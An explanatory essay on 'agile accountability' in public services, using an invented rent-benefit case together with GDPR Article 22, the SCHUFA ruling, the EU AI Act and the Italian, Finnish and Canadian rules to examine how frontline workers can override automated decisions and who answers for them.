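# Agile accountability: giving frontline public workers authority over automated systems

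## What agile accountability means for frontline public workers

Agile accountability is a loose label for a way of running public services in which frontline workers may depart from a rule or a computer's result if they give a reason. Someone reviews the reason soon afterwards, and the agency changes the rule or system if the reviewer finds a fault in it. Frontline workers are the public employees who deal with citizens and decide or prepare individual cases, such as benefit officers, housing inspectors, permit reviewers and social workers. Academic writers often call them street-level bureaucrats.

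Software now does much of the work of frontline public workers. In the Netherlands, computers made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). In other services, the software produces an automated recommendation (a score, a ranking or a proposed decision), which a worker accepts or overrides.

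In a hypothetical case, a woman who works part-time in a care home receives a monthly rent benefit for people whose regular earnings stay below 1,600 euros a month. She earns 1,200. In May her employer pays her an extra 900 euros in back wages from the winter, so her payroll record for that month shows 2,100. The agency's software compares this figure with the limit and proposes to end the benefit on 1 June, which will happen unless somebody acts. The officer handling the file can see that the proposal is wrong, because the scheme counts only regular earnings and a letter from the employer explains the extra payment.

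It is unclear who may act. The officer may be able to cancel the proposal at once, or may need a team leader to do it, or a technical unit in another city that takes six weeks to correct a record, while the rent is due on 1 June. It is also unclear who answers for what follows. If the benefit stops, the officer can point to the software, the programmer to the written specification, and the director to a procedure that everybody followed. If the officer cancels the proposal and an auditor later finds that the 900 euros was the first payment of a regular bonus, the officer may be the only one held responsible.

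### Accountability and discretion

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. This narrower meaning is more useful than the one in everyday politics, where accountability can mean almost any good quality of government.

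Each element matters. An agency that logs every cancelled proposal in a database that nobody opens is transparent at best, because no forum asks it any questions. Bovens also requires that some consequence be possible, though it need not be a punishment. He counts praise, bad publicity and a forum's power to block or amend a decision, and he includes ombudsmen, who often cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress for people through others.

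Large organisations make it hard to find the right actor. So many people touch a decision over the years that an agency's conduct can come from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the organisation answerable, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last is the most morally adequate, and medical tribunals treat doctors this way. Courts often prefer to address the organisation, which spares them the search for individuals. The rent benefit case needs both organisational and individual accountability. The woman should be able to hold the agency to account without first finding out who wrote the software. Inside the agency, the officer should answer for what he did with the employer's letter, and the designer for having the program read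 the payroll total.

Frontline workers answer for how they use their discretion. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis described discretion in 1969 as a public officer's freedom, within the limits of the officer's authority, "to choose among possible courses of action and inaction". Goldsmith and Yang (2026) quote this as the early, broad definition in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Because the definition includes inaction, an officer who has the power to stop a default and lets it run has also made a choice.

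Michael Lipsky's book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) applied the idea to frontline staff. Rules are ambiguous or contradictory and time is short, so workers develop routines to get through their cases. Those routines and decisions, Lipsky wrote, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this worked in the old Dutch student grants office. Officials knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

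Stories like these explain why people came to see discretion and accountability as being in conflict. Goldsmith and Yang attribute the conflict to standardisation. Audits and performance reviews work best when decisions follow one predictable pattern, but discretion produces decisions that vary with circumstances. An auditor can check ten thousand rent benefit files in an afternoon if the only question is whether the payroll figure exceeds 1,600 euros. If officers also weigh employers' letters, the auditor has to read those letters. Over the decades, governments responded by adding controls on frontline workers. Superiors had to sign decisions, legal staff vetted welfare decisions before they went out, and people could file formal objections or appeal to a court.

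Control also has drawbacks. Goldsmith and Yang cite research in which workers with very little discretion became less willing to carry out a policy. They also mention mandatory arrest rules, which make police conduct predictable even where an arrest does harm. They do not conclude that discretion and accountability are incompatible. A worker with wide discretion still has a duty to justify her decisions, though checking them takes more effort. If that is right, much of the conflict comes from the effort of checking, which an agency may be able to reduce.

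### Where the judgement went

Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers settled the old dispute in large agencies by moving discretion elsewhere. A street-level bureaucracy, where officials judge cases face to face, first becomes a screen-level one, where staff enter facts into fixed templates and a digital decision tree leaves them little to decide. It then becomes a system-level bureaucracy, where software handles ordinary cases from start to finish. The student grants office began this change in the mid-1960s, when it used computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the work around it, and computers took over more of the assessment.

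Zouridis and colleagues hold that discretion moved to the people who translate legislation into software, and more recently to the analysts who decide which kinds of case count as risky. These staff never see an individual claimant. In the rent benefit case, somebody decided, perhaps years earlier, that "earnings" would mean the total on the payroll record. That decision was an interpretation of the law, and it affects every claimant who receives back pay. Lipsky's remark about who really makes policy fits this person better than it fits the officer. Yet an appeal board can restore the woman's benefit without anyone asking how "earnings" came to be defined that way.

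Other scholars think that digital tools give frontline workers more room for judgement, because a worker with better information can decide more sensibly. Goldsmith and Yang describe the dispute as "curtailment" against "enablement" and find evidence for both. Much social work is too complicated for a system to capture, and staff who embrace digital tools still regard their own discretion as indispensable. Jorna and Wagenaar's study of Dutch subsidy allocation found that the monitoring system recorded workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Zouridis and colleagues interpret the study as showing that discretion had become hidden. They add that staff working through a screen could still manipulate the information they entered to get the outcome they wanted.

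That last observation is especially troubling for accountability, because workers who lose the open power to depart from a result may still do so secretly. An officer who cannot cancel the proposal can retype 2,100 as 1,200. The woman keeps her benefit, but the file contains a false figure and nobody learns that the software misreads back pay.

The two camps also disagree less than their names suggest, since they mostly describe different work. Zouridis and colleagues limit their argument to "production agencies" such as tax and social security offices, and make no claim about police, schools, courts or social work. Goldsmith and Yang report a consensus that the effect depends on the task, with workers losing discretion over routine tasks and sometimes gaining it over complex ones. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith, a Harvard professor of urban policy, gave hopeful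 examples of what better tools might allow. A traffic engineer could check pedestrian counts and crash data before adjusting a walk signal, and a health inspector could tell a first mistake from a pattern of unsafe behaviour. Goldsmith and Yang describe their paper as primarily conceptual, and it does not measure whether frontline decisions improve.

### Where the agile idea comes from

This use of "agile" comes from software development. In 2001 a group of programmers published a manifesto against the "waterfall" method, in which a team finishes each phase of a project before starting the next and often delivers a product that is already out of date. Agile teams release small pieces, watch people use them and revise. Mergel, Whitford and Ganapati (2020), in *Agile*, argue that governments can work this way beyond their computer projects. They want "responsible individual discretion" to count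 for more than standard procedure. They expect early attempts to fail, so they ask managers to give up the ideal of zero failure and to hold regular "retrospectives", in which a team reviews what happened and discusses how to do better. In a column, Mergel, Ganapati and Whitford (2020) add that teams need the right to make decisions as well as prepare them, and that managers should protect them from interference from above.

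They acknowledge that managers dislike taking the blame for results they did not control, and that an agency has to check each use of agile methods because these can contradict administrative law. Mergel later ran focus groups with public servants for *Social affordances of agile governance*. Some saw what the methods offered, while others misread or rejected them.

Casework differs from project work because the person affected can have a legal right to the outcome. The woman in the invented case has a right to her rent benefit if she meets the conditions, whereas nobody has a legal right to a particular software feature. The manifesto also ranks working software above comprehensive documentation, but a claimant needs documentation to appeal. Agile government therefore offers a fast pace and a readiness to revise, but much less guidance on who should judge a worker's decision and by what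 standard.

Charles Sabel and William Simon, legal scholars at Columbia University, treat policies as hypotheses that officials should test and revise in the light of experience. They trace this theory to the philosopher John Dewey in *Democratic Experimentalism* (2017). Its central device for frontline work is the rolling rule. Rules cover everything, but workers have instructions to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They must signal the departure in a way that triggers a review, and if the reviewers uphold it, the organisation rewrites the rule. In Sabel and Simon's account, an ordinary bureaucracy never authorises departures. It punishes them or, where it cannot enforce the rule consistently, ignores them.

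Sabel and Simon group rolling rules with three other practices: tracing unexpected failures to their root causes in the system, measuring performance, and peer review, in which a worker explains a decision to colleagues who respond and evaluate it. At a larger scale, a centre such as a ministry or a school district makes the same bargain with local units. It gives them broad discretion over how to reach common goals. In return, they report their results, accept comparison with others and explain themselves to peers and superiors. The centre revises the goals and measures as it learns. The models came from industry and the military, notably Toyota's production system and the US Navy's nuclear submarines. Sabel and Simon's earlier paper, *The Duty of Responsible Administration and the Problem of Police Accountability* (2014), argues that the current problems public agencies face need "more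 flexibility than rules permit and more transparency than discretion typically affords".

Sabel and Simon warn that these routines generate paperwork and meetings when adopted without a real wish to change practice. Managers can also use them to tighten control from the top, which staff experience as surveillance. Some workers will prefer predictable rules, and others, such as teachers and police officers used to little supervision, will resent having to explain what they do.

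The political scientist Archon Fung studied a related arrangement, which he called accountable autonomy, in Chicago's schools and police. In this arrangement, local groups of officials and residents choose their own methods, while a central authority supports them, monitors their results and steps in when they fail.

Goldsmith and Yang include artificial intelligence in what they call accountable discretion. Goldsmith explained it to the Harvard Kennedy School as giving frontline workers more room for common sense and professional judgement, while technology keeps their decisions "visible, reviewable, and fair". A supervisor who could once read only a small sample of inspections could analyse a whole team's and notice that one inspector issues warnings where the others issue fines. Goldsmith insists that such oversight must not become surveillance and that governments need clear limits on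 monitoring. Sabel and Simon put more emphasis on colleagues talking through a decision. Even with the data, someone would still have to ask an inspector the reasons for an unusual pattern.

### A working definition

"Agile accountability" is vaguer than any of these terms and has no settled definition, so a reader who finds it in a strategy document should check what the writer means. A usable definition can combine the speed and revision of agile government, Sabel and Simon's idea of signalled departure, and Goldsmith and Yang's insistence on visibility. This definition has four parts, and the rent benefit case shows why an agency needs all of them.

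1. Authority to depart. The officer may stop or change the automated result himself, within limits that the agency has published. Without this part he can only watch the error happen or falsify the input.
2. A stated reason. He records why: the employer's letter shows that 900 euros of the May figure is back pay. The reason gives a reviewer something to judge, and it gives the woman something to contest if a later decision goes against her.
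3. Prompt review. Someone who can question the officer reads the reason while the decision can still be corrected and while the officer remembers the case.
4. Revision. If the reason holds, the agency looks at how the software treats back pay and changes it, so that the next officer does not have to repeat the same correction.

The definition covers two kinds of departure. In the rent benefit case, the software misapplied the scheme's own rule, and the officer who corrects it is enforcing the law. If the scheme did count all earnings, including back pay, and the officer overrode the result because he thought it harsh, he would be departing from the rule itself to serve what he takes to be its purpose. Sabel and Simon's rolling rules allow this, but it needs a firmer legal basis, because a benefit officer cannot suspend a statute that leaves him no choice. Agencies can therefore give workers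 much more freedom to correct a faulty calculation than to depart from a clear law.

The alternative is accountability by compliance, in which a worker answers for having followed the rule.

| | Accountability by compliance | Agile accountability |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker must show | The decision followed the rule or the system's result | The decision served the rule's purpose, for a reason on file |
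| A departure | A breach, which managers punish or overlook | A signal that starts a review |
| Who reviews | Supervisors and auditors, against one standard | Colleagues and supervisors, who read the reason and ask about it |
| Usual consequence | A sanction, or a corrected decision | The decision stands or the reviewer corrects it; hiding a departure brings a sanction |
| The rule or system | Changes from the top, at long intervals | Changes when reviewed departures expose a fault |

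Real agencies mix the two. Dutch agencies must hear citizens' objections to their decisions, whatever their internal culture. Discipline also remains under the right-hand column. Sabel and Simon point out that such regimes can severely punish anyone who withholds information or falsifies reports. The officer who openly overrides the proposal and turns out to be mistaken should expect questions and a correction, but the one who retypes the payroll figure should expect harsher treatment, even though his claimant got the right amount.

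### The objection from equal treatment

Flexible rules threaten equal treatment, which is the most serious objection to agile accountability. Suppose a second woman in the same town also receives 900 euros in back pay, and her file goes to an officer who accepts the proposal. Two people in identical circumstances then get different results because different officers handled their files. The legal tradition that Bovens and Zouridis describe exists largely to prevent this. In continental Europe, the principle of legality requires officials to act on general rules that representative bodies have adopted and citizens can know in advance. Such rules are presumed to protect people from arbitrary treatment, like that of the student who received a smaller grant because she could sew.

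However, applying rules uniformly can mean treating unlike cases alike, as when a program consistently counts 900 euros of back pay as a rise in regular wages. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues against replacing civil servants with AI because algorithmic tools govern through statistical patterns, can mishandle atypical cases, and weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration.

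Sabel and Simon address a related worry, that collaborative rule-making favours participants with more resources, and they offer three safeguards. First, a neutral person can moderate, and weaker parties can receive money for research or help in arguing their position. Second, the law can set the default, the rule that governs until the parties agree, to protect the weaker side. Third, the law can exclude certain outcomes, such as explicit racial or gender discrimination. All three carry over to casework with some adjustment. A claimant can have an adviser. The benefit can continue while a question about it is open, which would have kept the woman from missing her rent. A list of forbidden grounds would have ruled out the sewing argument.

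The rolling rule supplies a further reply, probably the better one for benefits work. An upheld departure becomes part of the rule, so one officer's favour to one claimant turns into an entitlement for everybody in her position. On this reading, inequality lasts only from the first departure to the revision. Under informal discretion it has no such end point, because nobody writes the exception down. The reply depends entirely on the third and fourth parts of the definition. If an agency lets officers override the software but reviews the overrides slowly, or never changes the software, the inequality persists as it did in the student grants office, though the exceptions are now better recorded.

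Even an agency that revises its software quickly can leave past errors uncorrected. The second woman's officer accepted the default, so there was no departure or recorded reason to review. Revising the software helps people who receive back pay next year, but it doesn't help her unless the agency also searches its past decisions for the same error and reopens them. Sabel and Simon concede a more general limit, which is that officials can rarely specify in advance how inequality will affect an outcome, and so can rarely tell afterwards how far it did. In a benefits office, that inequality would include some claimants knowing to send in the employer's letter while others do not.

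## Dividing decisions among the worker, the system and the agency

The officer in the rent benefit case could see the error but did not know whether he had the authority to correct it. An agency prevents this by assigning decision rights before cases arrive. A decision right is the recognised authority to make, change, review or stop a particular decision. Because one claim involves several kinds of decision, an agency will assign some of them wrongly if it sets one rule for a whole service, such as that officers decide claims or that the software handles reassessments.

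### Finding the decision points

Decision points are the steps at which a citizen's result could have come out differently. The simplest way to find them is to work backwards from a letter the agency sends. The letter ending the woman's benefit follows from comparing 2,100 euros with a limit of 1,600, which was the only step that concerned her in particular. Before that, people had decided to use the payroll total as the measure of earnings, to repeat the comparison every month instead of once a year, and to let the result take effect without a signature.

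*Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) also takes the single decision task as its unit of analysis, meaning one instance in which somebody uses discretion to decide. Working at this level stops an agency from calling a whole service "suitable for automation" when only part of it is.

For each decision point, the agency needs to know which legal provision applies and whether it leaves a choice, where the information comes from, and what happens if nobody acts. It can then name who decides, who may override the automated result, who reviews, and who may change the rule. These should be roles that a new employee could find in the staff directory. Where software decides, the agency also has to name an official who answers for it, because software cannot explain itself to a forum or bear consequences.

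An invented agency might complete the table for the rent benefit like this.

| Decision point | Who decides | Who may override | Who reviews | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: is the application complete? | Software; the head of claims answers for it | Any officer, by accepting a different document | Team leader, from a monthly sample of applications that people abandoned | Head of claims |
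| Eligibility: does the claimant meet the conditions? | Software approves claims where all records agree and fall within the limits, and the head of claims answers for it; an officer decides all other claims and every ending of a benefit | The officer, alone and on the same day, with a written reason | A colleague from another team, within two weeks, for every override and every benefit that ends | Legal policy unit, which owns definitions such as "earnings" |
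| Amount: how much is due? | Software; the head of claims answers for it | The officer, who may correct a figure but not the formula | A second officer, for corrections above 100 euros a month | Parliament for the formula; legal policy unit for the program's reading of it |
| Fraud check: is there reason for an inquiry? | An investigator, with a risk score as advice | The investigator, who may close a flagged case or open an unflagged one | Audit unit, from a sample of both | Director, after hearing the data analysts and the data protection officer |
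| Sanction: should the claimant pay a penalty? | A panel of an officer, an investigator and a lawyer, who do not see the risk score | Nobody, as there is no automated result; the head of claims may lower the penalty | Objections committee, then a court | Parliament and the ministry |

Under this table, the woman's file goes to an officer because of her May figure of 2,100 euros, and nothing happens on 1 June unless he decides that it should. He reads the employer's letter, keeps the benefit running and writes a sentence about back pay, which a colleague reads within two weeks. Neither of them can redefine "earnings", but both know which unit can. The review covers decisions to end a benefit as well as overrides, so if an officer mistakenly ends the benefit of the other woman with back pay, a colleague will read that decision too.

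The rows depend on one another. Crowston and Bolici (2020) examine how automating one task with machine learning affects the tasks that depend on it. In the rent benefit, the intake form can undermine the eligibility decision. If the form has no place to upload an employer's letter, the officer will see only the payroll figure, and his power to override will be of little use.

The last column also depends on what kind of software the agency runs. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates hand-coded systems, whose rules people write, from systems that learn their rules from data. When a programmer has written "earnings = payroll total", the legal policy unit can find the line and have it rewritten. To change a learned fraud score, however, analysts have to alter the training data, the variables or the threshold and then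 test the new version on old cases. A lawyer can't do that alone, so the table assigns that decision to the director.

### Four ways to share a decision

In the first arrangement, the software makes a recommendation, and nothing takes effect until a worker acts on it. The investigator in the table works this way. This protects people from wrong results that nobody has checked, provided the worker really does check them. But decisions take longer, and a claimant whose file is behind five hundred others gets no money while she waits, much as if she had been refused.

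Alternatively, the system can set a default that takes effect on a given date unless somebody overrides it, like the proposal to end the woman's benefit on 1 June. The danger depends mostly on whether the default continues or ends a benefit. If a benefit wrongly continues, the agency loses some money that it may be able to recover, but if a benefit wrongly ends, the claimant loses income and may fall into rent arrears. When nobody overrides the default, it is also hard to tell afterwards whether an officer checked the file and agreed or never looked at it, so an agency that uses defaults should record whether anybody opened the file. Even an attentive officer may hesitate to override the system. Reviewing earlier research in *More than a digital system*, Giest and Klievink (2022) note that officials may decide according to what they expect their superiors or the digital system to confirm.

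Many large agencies want a third arrangement, in which the system decides routine cases and refers the rest. The person who writes the referral rule then has more influence than any officer. Suppose an agency reassesses 10,000 benefits a month and software clears 92 per cent of them. Officers receive the other 800 files, which take 400 hours at half an hour each, or about three full-time staff. If a more cautious rule refers 20 per cent, the work grows to 1,000 hours and needs seven or eight people. A manager with three officers will feel strong pressure to call more cases routine, and this will harm claimants with unusual payments. The software can also refer only what it can detect. It can easily spot a payroll total above the limit, but a claimant who qualifies for an exception that no database records will look ordinary.

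Michigan's unemployment agency planned for routine cases but not for the rest. Giest and Klievink report that it brought in MiDAS, an automated fraud detection system, and let go about a third of the staff who dealt directly with citizens. After criticism, it had to create new roles to oversee the system and its data. In their other case, the Dutch childcare allowance, the organisation changed only gradually, but officials' work changed radically, which led to faulty decisions. These two cases, reconstructed from legal and public documents, show that an agency may need its experienced staff most after it has automated, but they cannot show how often such changes go wrong.

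The last arrangement gives the decision to a team, as with the sanctions panel. Members bring different knowledge, and one person's prejudice or bad day has less effect on the decision. But a team is slow and expensive, and it can bring back the problem of many hands that Bovens described, because each member can blame the others. The panel can limit this by recording each member's vote and reasons.

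Other classifications sort systems by what the machine does. Crowston and Bolici list decision support, blended decision-making and complete automation, and Rystrøm and colleagues cite work that distinguishes whether AI suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. These labels are useful for describing a system but too coarse for a decision-rights table. "Blended" could mean a default with a Friday deadline or a referral that waits for an officer, and the woman keeps her rent in only one of these cases.

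### Choosing an arrangement

Young and colleagues use the term "artificial discretion" for the use of artificial intelligence to augment or automate administrative discretion. They start from the weaknesses of human judgement: officials predict badly in decisions such as whether to place a child in foster care, they get tired and are inconsistent, and some are biased or corrupt. Officials also cost money. In principle, artificial discretion can reduce all of these problems, so it should be compared with an unaided official doing the same task, not with a perfect decision. Before a benefit office rejects software for a 3 per cent error rate, it should know its officers' error rate.

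Young and colleagues recommend automation where a task needs little discretion, and decision support where the task is less structured, the data are scarce or the outcome is hard to define. Issuing a parking ticket, for example, needs far less discretion than intervening in a domestic dispute. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much discretion a task must involve before automation becomes the less effective choice, and they advise organisations to be cautious, especially with full automation.

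They add that automation can suit tasks where the quality of discretion varies a lot between officials. But the agency first has to read some of the files to learn why results differ. If two officers reach different results on back pay, one may be careless, or one may be reading letters that the other ignores. In the second case, the difference suggests that the task needs judgment, and automating it would entrench the worse practice.

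People can also change how much judgment a decision requires. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* describes an agreement that the Danish government reached in the summer of 2018 to simplify new legislation so that case management could be automated. A parliament may make such a change openly, and voters can object, but an agency can make it quietly, as the rent benefit's designer did by settling on the payroll total. A rule that leaves no choice can still produce an unfair result. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may unintentionally discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

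The agency should judge a decision's stakes (how much a wrong decision hurts) and its reversibility (whether a later correction repairs the harm) from the citizen's side. An 80-euro underpayment that matters little to the budget may matter a great deal to a part-time care worker. Paying a rent benefit three months late restores the money but not a lost flat. Where a correction would come too late, a person should look at the case before the result takes effect. The agency should also consider scale, because an officer's mistake affects only his own caseload, while a software mistake affects everyone the software is applied to. Many small, reversible errors can then amount to a serious one, and the agency may not have enough staff to reverse them all quickly.

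Automation usually makes financial sense where cases are numerous, because building a system costs a lot once and each further decision costs very little. Young and colleagues argue that artificial discretion is more efficient than human labour for any discrete task it can complete. If that is right, cost always favours automation and cannot help anyone tell suitable tasks from unsuitable ones. They warn against giving cost savings too much weight, and add that systems which scale easily tempt managers into overambitious, needlessly complex designs. Case volume is best considered last, to choose between arrangements that are already acceptable on other grounds.

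Officials collected most administrative records for some other purpose, such as paying wages or levying tax. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a high degree of uncertainty in such data, which makes predictions drawn from them unreliable. Before automating, an agency can take 200 closed files and compare what the database showed for a given field with what an officer had established by asking. If the two differ in six files, that is 3 per cent, or about 1,200 people in a scheme with 40,000 claimants. Two hundred files give only a rough estimate, but that is enough to show whether the software needs a referral rule for that field.

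These criteria explain the rows of the table. Intake involves many cases and little judgment, and a claimant can send a missing document the next day. Eligibility splits in two because most approvals are simple, while ending a benefit can do damage that back payment won't undo. Once the figures are right, the amount is arithmetic, so the officer has authority over the figures. The fraud score remains advice because the data are weak, since an agency mainly knows about fraud in the cases it chose to investigate. Penalties are rare and serious, and they depend on what the claimant understood and intended, which justifies the expense of a panel.

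Young and colleagues propose judging any use of artificial discretion by five criteria from the policy scholar Lester Salamon: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. For equity, they ask for comparisons with both full equality and the realistic alternatives. This is useful when an agency has to defend a row of its table to a council or a court, but their paper is a conceptual framework and leaves the officeholder to weigh equity against efficiency.

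### What the law fixes in advance

In the European Union, the main limit on an agency's choice among these arrangements is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and sets out suitable safeguards. A benefit office can rarely use the first two exceptions, because claimants have no ordinary contract with it and people who need the money for rent can hardly refuse consent freely, so it usually needs a law that authorises the decision.

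When software approves a claim, the approval has legal effects even if the claimant is pleased with it. The agency therefore needs a statute authorising the automated part of the table's eligibility row, and probably the amount row as well. Adding an employee who just clicks "confirm" does not remove this requirement. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that under the European data protection authorities' guidelines a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In practice, an officer's authority depends on time, information and backing from managers.

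In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended the reach of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The state's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

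Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was about whether the decision was the score or the bank's refusal of the loan. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the company that made the score would owe the person no explanation, having decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced.

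The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A national law that makes an exception, for example for automated benefit decisions, must require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. It must also give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

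A score's legal status depends more on how strongly people draw on it than on whether the agency calls it "advice". The constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on the referring court's account of what banks actually do, so evidence of practice will matter in later cases. Suppose an outside company supplies the rent benefit agency's fraud score, and payments stop for 98 of every 100 people it flags. A court could well find that the company's score was the decision. The invented agency's table reduces that risk, because a flag leads only to an investigator's judgement and no payment stops because of a score. The agency would still be wise to count how often investigators close flagged cases, and to secure in its purchase contract enough information to explain the score. The ruling concerned separate organisations, so its reasoning about the gap in protection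 applies less neatly where one agency both produces the score and acts on it. There, a claimant can argue more directly that the agency's own decision was in effect automated.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the part on AI took effect in July 2026.

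The EU's AI Act adds duties for human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefit agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. An agency that builds its own system has both sets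 of duties.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but delayed their application. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by product legislation. Most of them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also softened the duty to promote AI literacy. Agencies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers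 for high-risk systems, so agencies still need to train the benefit officers who oversee them.

Much ordinary benefit software may fall outside the AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, such as a program that compares a payroll total with 1,600. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing whether or not the software counts as AI. When a simple program makes a costly mistake, as in the back pay case, the claimant's protection will come mainly from data protection and administrative law.

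### Three national models

Article 14 of Law 132 of 23 September 2025, the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lets public bodies use AI to work faster and better, but only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which the body used AI. People affected must be able to learn how the system works and to trace its use. A bar association's summary, Ordine Avvocati Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, adds that the law creates no duties beyond the European ones, so Article 14 serves mainly as a principle for interpreting the rest.

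The Italian rule gives citizens a person to hold responsible, which helps when a court or other oversight body needs to identify who is accountable. But if "solely responsible" comes to mean the officer who signed, he will answer for a definition that he did not write and cannot change. A decision-rights table can help by showing that the legal policy unit is responsible for the definition, but the table is an internal document, and a court would start from the statute.

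Finland determines what can be automated by the kind of decision, under rules it added to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the applicable law, which in effect keeps systems that learn their own rules from making the final decision. Anyone affected must generally be able to request a correction free of charge. The Information Management Act requires the authority to document the processing rules, control their quality and formally approve an automated procedure before using it.

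Officials answer for these rules and their supervision under Finland's ordinary principles of official liability. The Finnish model thus places accountability where Zouridis and colleagues found discretion, with the people who turn legislation into software. Its weak point is that the authority must judge in advance which matters need individual consideration. An authority that overlooked back pay would have classed "earnings" as a simple comparison, in good faith and with complete documentation. A claimant or an ombudsman could at least use the documents to find the mistake.

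Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets how much human involvement a decision needs according to how serious its effects could be. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued it in 2019 as a policy that binds federal departments but is not a statute. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Level I covers effects that are slight, brief and reversible, and level IV covers very serious effects that are irreversible and perpetual. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

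Of the three, the Canadian rule follows the criteria of stakes and reversibility most closely, and it doesn't make departments spend officers' time on trivial decisions. However, the department assesses itself and rates the system as a whole. A rent benefit system might be rated level II on the assumption that the office can restore a stopped payment within days, even though a few claimants will lose their homes before it does. Unless the agency added its own referral rule, those claimants would get only the protection designed for the average case.

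The woman with the back pay would have a different safeguard in each country. A Finnish authority would have to determine whether distinguishing regular earnings from a one-off payment requires individual consideration and, if so, have an official consider it. A Canadian department would have to assess how badly and how permanently a wrongly stopped benefit hurts people. In Italy an official would have to make the decision, but only if the software counts as AI. The Italian law uses the EU AI Act's definition, so a hand-coded comparison of 2,100 with 1,600 may well fall outside Article 14, in which case she would have to rely on the GDPR and general administrative law.

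## Giving the worker a real power to override

Under the decision-rights table, an officer can override the rent benefit software alone and on the same day if he writes down a reason. An override is a worker's decision to depart from an automated recommendation or default. But suppose the officer has eleven files to close before he goes home, the employer's letter is in a separate document archive, and his screen has a large "confirm" button and a small menu that leads to a correction form. He will probably end the woman's benefit, even though he has the authority to keep it running.

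### Why the formal right is often empty

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a person in charge can always overrule an automated system. It explains that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to question it. Others notice an error but have no workable way to intervene.

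Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can discourage workers from overriding a system even when they formally have the right to. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that these employees had, in theory, the power and the understanding to override the system.

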